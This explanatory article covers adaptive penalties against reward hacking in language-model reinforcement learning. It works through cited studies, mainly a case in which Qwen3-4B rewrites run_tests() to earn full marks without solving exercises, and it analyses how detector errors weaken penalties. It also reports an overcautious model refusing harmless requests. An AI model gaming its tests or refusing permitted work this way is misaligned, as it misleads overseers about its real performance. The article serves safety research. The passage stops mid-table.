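# Adaptive penalties against reward hacking

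## Reward hacking and the three ways a penalty can adapt

An adaptive penalty is a deduction from a model's training score that changes during training. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a scoring procedure gives each of the model's outputs a number (the reward) and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use penalties because a model can earn a high score without doing what they wanted. They change the penalties during training because the model's behavior changes too, and a penalty that fits its early behavior may miss its later behavior.

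*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) sets up a clear case of reward hacking. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, solved programming exercises and received 3 points for a program that passed every test and half a point for one that compiled. Each exercise mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the answer. If the model included its own run_tests() in its answer, that function replaced the real one. The answer could then earn the full 3 points even if the new function checked nothing or printed values instead of comparing them.

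The *intended goal* is what the designers want, here a program that solves the exercise. The points for passing tests are a *proxy reward*, the score that training maximises as a stand-in for that goal. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without achieving the intended goal.

Designers usually can't measure the goal they intend, so they reward a proxy for it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but fall back on clicks and watch time. A proxy can go wrong by giving the right concerns the wrong weights, by substituting one quantity for another, or by measuring over too small an area. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, average speed was the proxy for commuting time. Small models learned to merge a car onto the highway without disturbing other traffic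 much. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty proxies, and five led to a fall in the true reward.

Many authors call reward hacking "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, apply the term to behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose. Their leading example is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. Usage differs only over *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that produces the score. Some writers distinguish it from gaming, but the line is hard to draw. The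 rewritten run_tests(), for example, can be described as an unintended way of passing or as interference with the scoring. The choice of description makes no difference for the purposes of a penalty.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition. It needs the notion of a *policy*, which is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns by the intended goal, and J₂(π) for what it earns by the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

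J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Under this definition, the proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, so moving from π′ to π would raise the score but lower what the score is meant to measure. The definition does not require that training make that move.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackability with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. The proxy ranks the two options in the opposite order from the owner, so it is hackable. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, provided that what it omits never outweighs what it includes.

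Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies, including randomized ones, a proxy reward and the true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not help. A proxy can be both simpler than the goal and unhackable only over a narrower set, such as a finite list of policies. The proof covers finite environments with rewards that depend on the current state and action.

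Subtracting a penalty from a proxy reward produces another reward function. Under the theorem's conditions, that function remains hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the intended goal does. A designer who adds a penalty can therefore expect to remove one reversal but leave others. However, Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that no training run would encounter, and they stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

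*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a more forgiving definition. Given a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under it, the paper calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it gets less true reward than the base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning, so the proxy is hackable if maximising the score would leave the model worse than it was before training. This definition misses some cases that matter, because a model that improves a little through honest work and then hacks the rest of its score may still get more true reward than the base policy.

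### How training reinforces a hack

Once the policy finds a hack, the hack tends to spread because of how the training loop works. In the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) family of methods, a common choice for language models, one training step runs as follows.

1. The policy receives a prompt x and samples a group of G answers to it, y₁ to y_G. Each answer is a *rollout*.
2. A program, or a model trained on human preferences (a *reward model*), gives each rollout a reward rᵢ.
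3. The procedure computes each rollout's *advantage*, its reward minus the average of the group: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.
4. An update to the policy's parameters makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) omits this step, as does the formula above. Dividing by a positive number changes the advantage's size but not its sign, and the sign determines whether the update reinforces a rollout. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method depends entirely on how a completion compares with other completions from the same prompt.

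A group of four rollouts in the programming case might include one that solves the exercise and earns 3.5 points, and another that fails to solve it, rewrites run_tests() and also earns 3.5. The other two compile, fail the unmodified tests and earn 0.5 each. The average is 2, so the correct program and the hack both have an advantage of +1.5, and the update strengthens them equally. Training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates its intent just as it would reinforce a real solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes this point about software agents that modify or delete their tests.

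A penalty enters at the second step of the loop. In place of r(x,y), the procedure uses

r(x,y) − λ·h(x,y).

Here h(x,y) is 1 if the rollout has some unwanted *feature*, such as a rewritten test function, and 0 if it does not. The *penalty weight* λ is the number of points that the feature costs. Applied to the same four rollouts, the formula gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Reward before penalty | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 3 |
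|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1.75 | +2.25 |
| Rewritten run_tests() | 3.5 | +1.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.25 | −0.75 |

With a weight of 1, the hack still has a positive advantage, so the update still strengthens it, but less than before. With a weight of 3, the update weakens the hack, but no more than it weakens an honest failure. The penalty also raises the advantage of the correct program, which never had the feature, because it lowers the group average that each rollout's reward is compared with.

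The symbol h stands for the output of a *detector*, and detectors make mistakes. A detector may be a search for a certain word, a second language model that reads the rollout (a *judge*), or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations (a *probe*). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses environments with deliberately planted hacks, which makes it possible to define a function that equals 1 exactly when an action triggers a hack. In other settings, h is only the detector's output, and the table above holds only if the detector classified all four rollouts correctly.

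### What can change during training

Most penalties stay fixed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme for a mathematics problem that deducts 0.3 from a solution that goes in circles without reaching the exact answer and 0.5 from one that omits the required box around its final answer. The designers chose both the deductions and the behaviours they apply to before training began. They also stopped the total from falling below zero, so a solution that lacks a box and is worth less than 0.5 before deductions loses nothing more by going in circles. This is not apparent from the list of penalties alone, and a fixed scheme cannot correct it once training has started.

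A penalty becomes *adaptive* when its weight, its list of targets or its detector changes during training in response to what the policy does. With a subscript t for the training step, the general form is

r(x,y) − Σⱼ λⱼ,ₜ · hⱼ,ₜ(x,y),

where the sum runs over the features j on the list at step t. A fixed penalty is the special case in which nothing depends on t.

**The weight.** With a fixed weight, the designers must guess the right size in advance. Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct program, but they kept the weight constant within each run, so they compared only fixed penalties. An adaptive weight follows a rule. The rule might raise the weight, λ, while more than one rollout in a hundred has the penalised feature and lower it once fewer do. The designers then choose a tolerable rate of the behaviour, and the rule sets the weight.

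A penalty can adapt by changing **the list of features** it penalizes. A fixed list covers only the bad habits that somebody thought of beforehand. In Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues, a language model reads samples of recent rollouts every few steps, adds a penalty when it finds a new bad habit, and drops a penalty that no sampled rollout triggers any longer. The list and the weights can change independently, and Dynalize changes only the list, keeping the weight of every item at 0.5.

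A penalty can adapt by improving its **detector** while the target stays the same. A fixed detector has fixed blind spots, and training rewards any rollout that falls into one. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack, then used it as the detector in new runs. This revises the detector between runs, whereas a fully adaptive detector would be retrained within a single run, on rollouts from the current policy.

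When the detector is a judge working from a written description, a new target is hard to separate from a better detector. Rewording "opens with a stock phrase" as "opens with 'Okay' or a similar filler" changes both what counts as an offence and how the judge recognises it. Changing r itself is a different remedy. Baldo and colleagues also retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, which repairs the proxy, whereas a penalty only subtracts from it.

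### Optimiser, policy and penalty writer

Reward hacking under an adaptive penalty involves an optimiser, a policy and a penalty writer, each with access to different information. No single agent receives the penalty, understands it and looks for a way round it, though it is easy to write as if one did.

The *optimiser* is the procedure that changes the policy's parameters. For each rollout, it takes the text and a number called the advantage, and computes how to make the text more or less likely. It does not receive the reason for the number, so it treats a score of 0.5 for a penalised hack the same as a score of 0.5 for an honest failure.

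The *policy* is what the optimiser changes. It takes in a prompt and puts out an answer, and in the ordinary set-up its input never includes its score. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares the process to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, which after some generations produces dogs that sit, although none was ever given a biscuit. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, similarly argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a policy with a high reward need not have reward as its aim. The policy can even learn something other than what was rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall the well-known case of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level.

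This argument has limits for language models, because a policy that never reads its score can still have information about how the score is produced. Turner's essay leaves open what prior training on human text changes, and that training may give a model a good deal of information about tests and graders before reinforcement learning starts. In the programming case, the prompt even names the function that will evaluate the answer.

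The *penalty writer* is the person or model that decides what to penalise, and is the only one of the three that needs a reason for penalising it. Dynalize separates the roles completely, using different language models for the policy, the penalty writer and the judge that applies the penalties. The judge receives the writer's description of the offence, while the optimiser receives only a rollout with 0.5 subtracted from its score.

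## Choosing which features to penalise

High-scoring rollouts have many features in common, most of them harmless. Three tests help the penalty writer choose which ones to penalise. First, rollouts with the feature must score higher on the proxy reward than the intended goal warrants. Second, the feature must appear in a growing share of rollouts as training goes on. Third, it must be possible to produce a good output without the feature.

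A rewritten run_tests() meets all three criteria, because it can earn full points for a program that solves nothing, it becomes common once training has found it, and no honest solution needs it. Length is a harder case. A reward model may score long answers too highly, and answers may then grow during training, but some questions need a long answer. A flat penalty on length would lower the scores of those answers too.

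Each test protects against a different mistake. If the proxy doesn't overpay for a feature, a penalty adds a distortion to the score instead of removing one. If the feature stays rare, the penalty corrects almost nothing, but the detector can still flag honest rollouts by mistake. If good outputs need the feature, the penalty trains the policy to produce worse ones.

Some features are faults only when they appear in many replies. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write a counsellor's replies using only a reward model's score, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, but a penalty applies to each rollout separately and deducts as much for the first "Okay" as for the thousandth. It therefore can't discourage overuse without also discouraging occasional use. This hardly matters for "Okay", which a good reply never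 needs, but it matters more for features that good replies sometimes need.

Baldo and colleagues build rough versions of two of the tests into their penalty writer's search. They label each sampled rollout with the sign of its advantage and direct the search to the positive ones, since the reward model already discourages features typical of the rest. They keep a candidate feature only if it appears in answers to at least two different prompts.

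### Comparing rollouts on the same prompt

The check for overpayment starts with a matched comparison. Take a prompt x for which the policy has produced several rollouts, some with the feature and some without. The reward gap is

D(x) = (mean reward of rollouts with the feature) − (mean reward of rollouts without it).

The gap for the feature is the average of D(x) over all prompts that have rollouts of both kinds. GRPO already samples a group of rollouts for every prompt, so the comparison needs no extra generation.

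Suppose a model writes eight replies to one prompt. The three that open with "Okay" have a mean reward of 0.8 and the other five have a mean of 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. The gap is computed separately for each prompt because prompts differ in difficulty. If "Okay" were most common on easy prompts, where every reply scores well, pooling all the prompts would produce a gap even if the word had no effect on reward.

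The gap also indicates how the next update will affect replies with the feature. If a share p of the group has the feature, the average advantage of those rollouts is (1 − p)·D(x). In the example this is 5/8 × 0.3, or about 0.19, so on average the update makes replies that open with "Okay" more likely.

The same formula is a reason to run the check early, because the average advantage shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Once every rollout in a group has the feature, there are none without it for comparison. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to write short stories, and by the end almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. At that stage few groups would have included a story without the word.

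A positive gap can reflect a real difference in quality. In the programming exercises, for example, correct programs should score higher than programs that fail the tests, and they do. The excess reward is the part of the gap that a difference in quality doesn't explain. To estimate it, the penalty writer needs a measure of quality that is independent of the proxy, such as human ratings or an external benchmark.

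*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) draws this distinction for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The model gave higher scores to answers that dealt directly with the task and to explanations in ordered steps, and He and colleagues count both as real improvements. It also gave higher scores to friendly, validating phrasing, which has less to do with quality and may accompany flattery.

### Why the gap does not show a cause

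Matching on the prompt doesn't control for other differences between rollouts. Replies that open with "Okay" may also be warmer, and the reward model may give warmer replies higher scores. The gap for "Okay" would then be positive even if the word itself had no effect on the score.

A feature that merely accompanies something the reward model scores highly will spread along with it, because the optimiser reinforces whole rollouts. Whether a feature causes high reward or only accompanies it therefore matters little for predicting spread, but it matters a lot for choosing a penalty. Penalising "Okay", for example, would remove the word but leave in place whatever the reward model was overrating.

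*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the quantity that the penalty writer would like to have, which is the average change in reward when a response gains the feature and everything else about it stays the same. Ordinary data doesn't show both versions of a response, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add or remove the feature. However, GPT-4o also changes other things when it rewrites a response.

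In their test case, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should make no difference to its score. One review with errors began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked. The new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

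Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time so that it began with a vowel again. The errors stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As they put errors into more of the words, the estimates from the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to it.

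The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. It is fairly cheap, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

Length is probably the most familiar candidate for a penalty. On several public reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to correct the length bias of an earlier one. The improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the correction may have accidentally penalised complexity. Designers can expect this kind of harm when they penalise a feature because of a correlation.

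He et al. test whether a suspected feature affects a reward model's scores by editing two responses to the same prompt. They add the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of the explanations that GPT-4o proposed passed both checks. When they trained smaller language models on the outcomes of such checks, the pass rate rose to 38–48%.

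These checks compare each edited response with its original, so they can have the problem that Reber and colleagues found with single rewrites. Requiring success in both directions offers some protection, because an editor that always tidied the text would tend to raise the score both times and so fail the removal check. Some true explanations probably fail too, because the edit was clumsy. Even so, a plausible explanation of a high score is weak evidence that the feature it names caused it.

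A search can also miss the feature. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for superficial features that separate preferred from rejected answers. On a benchmark of human preferences, it recovered the known effects of length and formatting without being prompted to look for them. On one subset, however, none of its 95 candidates reached significance. The subset may have had no superficial signal, or it may have had one that the search could not express.

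*SteerRM* (2026) compares matched texts with and without Markdown formatting to find the internal features of a reward model that respond to it. The selection of features was unstable with 50 pairs, but with about 100 or more it was comparable to the selection from 500. Formatting is easy to add or remove cleanly, so subtler features may well need more pairs.

### OpenAI's goblin audit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The case is useful because the audit produced evidence on all three tests.

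After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Even after such a rise the word could still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming. Use rose more sharply with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated a second time.

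This time the mentions led to a source, "Nerdy", which was one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure shows how consistent the effect was across datasets, but not how large the difference in scores was.

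The evidence also shows only a correlation. OpenAI designed the reward to encourage playful writing, and playful answers may be more likely both to score well and to mention goblins. OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards for creature metaphors, but the feedback loop it describes begins with a reward for playful style, and some of the rewarded examples contained creature words as a verbal tic. Removing the goblins from high-scoring answers and rescoring those answers would help to show how much the reward favoured the goblins themselves rather than the playful style.

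Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, even though the Nerdy reward was never applied to them. According to OpenAI, this happened because training on one style affected the others, and because some of the model's outputs were added to the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

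Whether good outputs could do without a creature word depended on the word. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Penalising a list of creature words would have penalised honest answers about frogs, and presumably some about pigeons and trolls. Good answers can do without irrelevant creatures, but a word match can't detect irrelevance.

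OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creature words instead of adding a penalty. It also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and filtered training data that contained the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of animals or creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

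Removing the reward was probably the better remedy here. It requires no penalty weight and no detector during training, and OpenAI no longer needed the signal because it was retiring the personality. A penalty during reinforcement learning would also have left the mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data. Penalties are more useful where the excess reward is mixed with a signal that the designers want to keep, as in a single reward model that scores counselling replies.

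### Guided local search

When several features pass the tests, the penalty writer also has to decide which to penalise first. Operations research has an explicit rule for this. *Guided local search and its application to the traveling salesman problem* (Voudouris and Tsang, 1999) describes a method for combinatorial search, in which a program looks for the best of an enormous number of arrangements. In the travelling salesman problem, each arrangement is a tour that visits every city, and the best tour is the shortest.

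Local search starts with some tour, makes a small change that shortens it, and repeats this until no small change helps. The result is a *local optimum*, which may be much longer than the best tour. Guided local search gets the program moving again by penalising features of the tour on which it is stuck. A feature here might be "goes directly from city A to city B". The program then minimises

h(s) = g(s) + λ·Σᵢ pᵢ·Iᵢ(s).

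Here g(s) is the length of tour s, Iᵢ(s) is 1 if the tour has feature i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ counts how often the method has penalised that feature. The program adds the penalties because it is minimising a length, whereas a penalty on a reward is subtracted.

At each local optimum, the method computes for every feature that is present

cost of the feature / (1 + its penalties so far),

and adds 1 to the penalty of the feature with the largest value. If several features tie for the largest value, it penalises all of them. The cost of travelling from A to B is simply the distance between them. The division stops the method from penalising the most expensive feature every time.

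Suppose three features, A, B and C, have costs of 6, 4 and 2, and all three are present at every local optimum.

| Local optimum | Penalties so far (A, B, C) | Cost / (1 + penalties) | Feature penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 2 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 2 | B |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2 | A |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | A, B and C |

After the fourth round the penalties are 3, 2 and 1, in the same proportion as the costs. The next four rounds repeat the pattern, bringing them to 6, 4 and 2. As Voudouris and Tsang intend, the method penalises features with a frequency proportional to their cost. They add that equal penalties tend to cancel out, because a move exchanges some features for others and only the difference in their penalties matters. If every feature has a penalty of 1, the search behaves as if every penalty were 0.

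The rule would be easy to apply to a list of suspect features in a training run, but the costs are the obstacle. Voudouris, Tsang and Alsheddy (2010) explain in *Guided local search* that features and their costs normally come directly from the objective. This works because the objective is right. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, everyone agrees that the tour should be short. The penalties only help the search escape local optima, and the method returns the solution that scores best on the original objective, without the penalties.

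In reward hacking, the proxy itself is faulty. A cost derived from it, such as the reward gap D, would be largest for whatever the proxy rewards most, which in the programming exercises includes passing the tests honestly. The costs therefore have to come from a source other than the proxy. One reasonable choice would be to estimate how much the proxy over-rewards a feature and multiply that by the share of rollouts that have it, but the estimate also needs an independent measure of quality.

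### Splitting a learned reward

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples of hacking to supply the missing information. The method starts with two versions of a language model, from before and after training on a reward model's scores, and assumes no access to the reward model. It aims to reconstruct the reward from the change in behaviour, split it into parts, and identify which parts are responsible for the hacks.

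The reconstruction relies on a standard relation between a reward and the policy that training on it produces. Up to a scaling factor, the reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x,y) = log[π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt.

A response has a high reward if training made it much more probable. The unknown constant does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Beigi and colleagues estimate R by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five, where the other four come from the original model.

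They then pass the network's internal activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that expresses them as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and the total reward is the sum of the features' contributions. A language model labels the features afterwards by summarising the texts that activate them most.

The selection uses a set of known hacks. For each feature i, Beigi and colleagues calculate its average contribution to the reward on the hacked examples, H̄ᵢ, and compare it with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of its contribution in general:

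zᵢ = (H̄ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

A feature goes into the hacking part if H̄ᵢ is positive and zᵢ is above 2. Suppose a helpfulness feature contributes 0.8 on hacked examples and 0.7 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is 0.5, so it stays in the clean part even though its contribution is large. A padding feature that contributes 0.5 on hacked examples and 0.1 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a z of 4 and goes into the hacking part. The rule selects features that contribute more than usual on hacked examples rather than features that contribute a lot everywhere, but it does not check whether the selected features are also necessary for good outputs.

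With the reward split into R_clean and R_hack, Beigi and colleagues offer four repairs:

1. **Clean reward optimisation** trains the model further on R_clean alone.
2. **Adversarial reward shaping** trains it on R_clean − η·R_hack, where η is a fixed penalty weight.
3. **Constrained optimisation** maximises R_clean while keeping the average of R_hack below a limit, which an automatically adjusted multiplier enforces.
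4. **Feature-guided distillation** samples 16 answers to each prompt, selects the one that scores best on R_clean − R_hack, discards it if its hacking part is still too large, and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

Beigi and colleagues first tested the reconstruction on five reward models they could inspect. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the abstract gives only the highest figure. When they trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 45.8–49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

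The hacking part, R_hack, also served as a detector. Beigi and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a hacked response scores higher than an honest one; random guessing gives 0.5. R_hack reached 0.86 to 0.91 on three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for the proxy reward and simple rules such as flagging long answers. For excessive length, the method picked out 22 features, including wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

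The repairs were tested in three ways. The first test used a known reward model as the true reward, to measure the gap between the proxy and true rewards. The second compared answers of equal length, to check whether quality had improved apart from length. The third counted how often an overcautious model refused harmless requests.

| Training method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Harmless requests refused |
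|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward only | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Fixed length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Clean reward optimisation | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial reward shaping | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |
| Constrained optimisation | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Feature-guided distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% |

All four repairs did better than the fixed length penalty on every measure in the table. Distillation had the highest win rate and needed a quarter or less of the computing time the others need, though Beigi and colleagues rank it last of the four.

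The first two repairs show how much a penalty adds to no longer rewarding a feature, which was OpenAI's remedy for the goblins. Clean reward optimisation only stops rewarding the hack, and it raised the true reward by 0.69. Adversarial shaping also subtracts a penalty, and it raised the true reward by 0.86. The penalty therefore accounted for about a fifth of the total improvement, and the rest came from no longer rewarding the hack.

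Good outputs may need some of the penalised features, as the refusals show. The hacking part for the overcautious model included stock refusal phrases, but a model needs some way to refuse harmful requests. A crude penalty could have taught it to stop refusing altogether. Under adversarial shaping, however, its refusal rate rose from 89.8% to 91.2% on harmful requests and fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless ones.

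The method has two limits that matter for adaptive penalties. It works only after training has finished, and Beigi and colleagues describe running it inside the training loop as an open challenge. It also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of a given kind of hack, so someone must already know what the hack looks like. OpenAI, for example, would have had no examples to label before someone there noticed the goblins.

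## How large a penalty must be when the detector makes mistakes

If a detector made no mistakes, the smallest penalty that removes the incentive to hack would be the difference between the reward for a hack and the reward for an honest attempt. Real detectors miss some hacks, so the average hack loses less than the full penalty. They also flag some honest attempts, so those lose reward too. Both kinds of error increase the penalty needed.

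### The break-even weight

Let H be the proxy reward for a hack and S the average proxy reward for an honest attempt, both before the penalty. The detector flags a share d of the hacks (its *recall*) and a share f of the honest rollouts (its *false-positive rate*). Each flagged rollout loses λ points. On average,

a hack earns H − λd, and
an honest attempt earns S − λf.

The honest attempt earns more when

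λ > (H − S) / (d − f).

The right-hand side is the *break-even weight*. If the penalty weight is below this value, hacks have a positive average advantage over honest attempts at the same prompt, and the update makes hacks more common, while a weight above it makes them rarer.

The numerator is the excess reward the proxy gives the hack. The denominator measures how well the detector tells hacks from honest work, and high recall alone doesn't make it large. If a detector flags 90% of hacks and 85% of honest rollouts, the denominator is only 0.05, so the weight would have to be 20 times the excess reward. If d equals f, no weight is enough, and if d is smaller than f, the penalty makes hacking more attractive.

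The same difference governs training with a faulty grader. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the case in which the only reward comes from a grader that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. They write J for the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. In their model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

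where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, take over if J is negative, and show no trend if J is zero. Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python exercises with deliberately added grading errors, and accuracy rose or fell with the sign of J as the model predicts.

In that setting, any grader better than chance is eventually good enough, and its errors mainly cause delay. A penalty must also outweigh the proxy reward, which favors hacking, so λ(d − f) must exceed H − S, not just zero.

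### The programming exercises as a worked example

In Wong and colleagues' exercises, a successful hack earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct program, and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. When hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of the exercises, so an honest attempt earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, 1.95 less than a successful hack.

Wong and colleagues don't publish break-even weights, so the ones below are calculated from their rewards, solve rates and detection rates, assuming every honest program compiles. With d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the weight must exceed 1.95/0.8 ≈ 2.44. With d = 0.7 and f = 0.3, it must exceed 1.95/0.4 ≈ 4.88. The second detector still classifies 70% of rollouts correctly, but it requires twice the penalty.

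Wong and colleagues give average rewards for one case, which we can use to check the formula. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is right 90% of the time, they put the expected reward at 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. The formula gives 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 and 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. They mention penalties only on correct programs that the detector flags by mistake, which would make the second figure about 1.45, so 1.25 evidently also includes penalties on failed honest attempts that the detector flags. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a hack under either calculation.

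The solve rate matters because it determines what an honest attempt is worth. Wong and colleagues built training sets on which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% or 49% of the exercises. At the two extremes and at the 35% of the worked example, the weights are:

| Solve rate | Average honest reward | Overpayment of the hack | Break-even weight, d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | Break-even weight, d = 0.7, f = 0.3 |
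|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 35% | 1.55 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 4.88 |
| 49% | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.91 | 3.83 |

A hack pays the same on every exercise, but honest work pays less on hard ones. Hard exercises therefore need larger penalties.

These figures are averages over many exercises, whereas GRPO compares a rollout only with others from the same prompt. With the better detector and a weight of 3, hacking still earns more reward than an honest attempt on any exercise that the model solves less than 20% of the time. On an exercise it never solves, the average reward is 0.8 for a hack and 0.2 for an honest attempt. A penalty that looks sufficient for the whole training set can therefore still favor hacking on the hardest exercises, and the policy may then start hacking on the others too.

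### Random errors and real detectors

The formula treats d and f as fixed. To find out how much this matters, Wong and colleagues compared detectors whose errors were purely random with detectors that developers could actually use.

The researchers made the random detectors by flipping true labels at random until 90%, 70% or 50% were right. For a real probe, they trained a classifier on examples of deceptive text unrelated to the exercises. For a real judge, they gave Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. In the basic set-up, each flagged rollout lost 3 points, the same number a correct program gained.

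Each condition had ten training runs of Qwen3-4B, each with a different random seed, which changed the order of the exercises. A coding run lasted 400 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. A run counted as hacked if its hacks outnumbered its correct programs, or if its rate of correct programs fell below half the original model's.

Most runs with the real probe or the real judge still ended in hacking. After training, the models trained against the judge were slightly better at programming than the original model, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse. The random detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved learning at least as well as the real detectors, even where the real detector started with the same or higher accuracy.

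The detection rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training partly explain this. The break-even weights in the last column again assume a solve rate of 35%.

| Detector | Recall (d) | False-positive rate (f) | d − f | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.44 |
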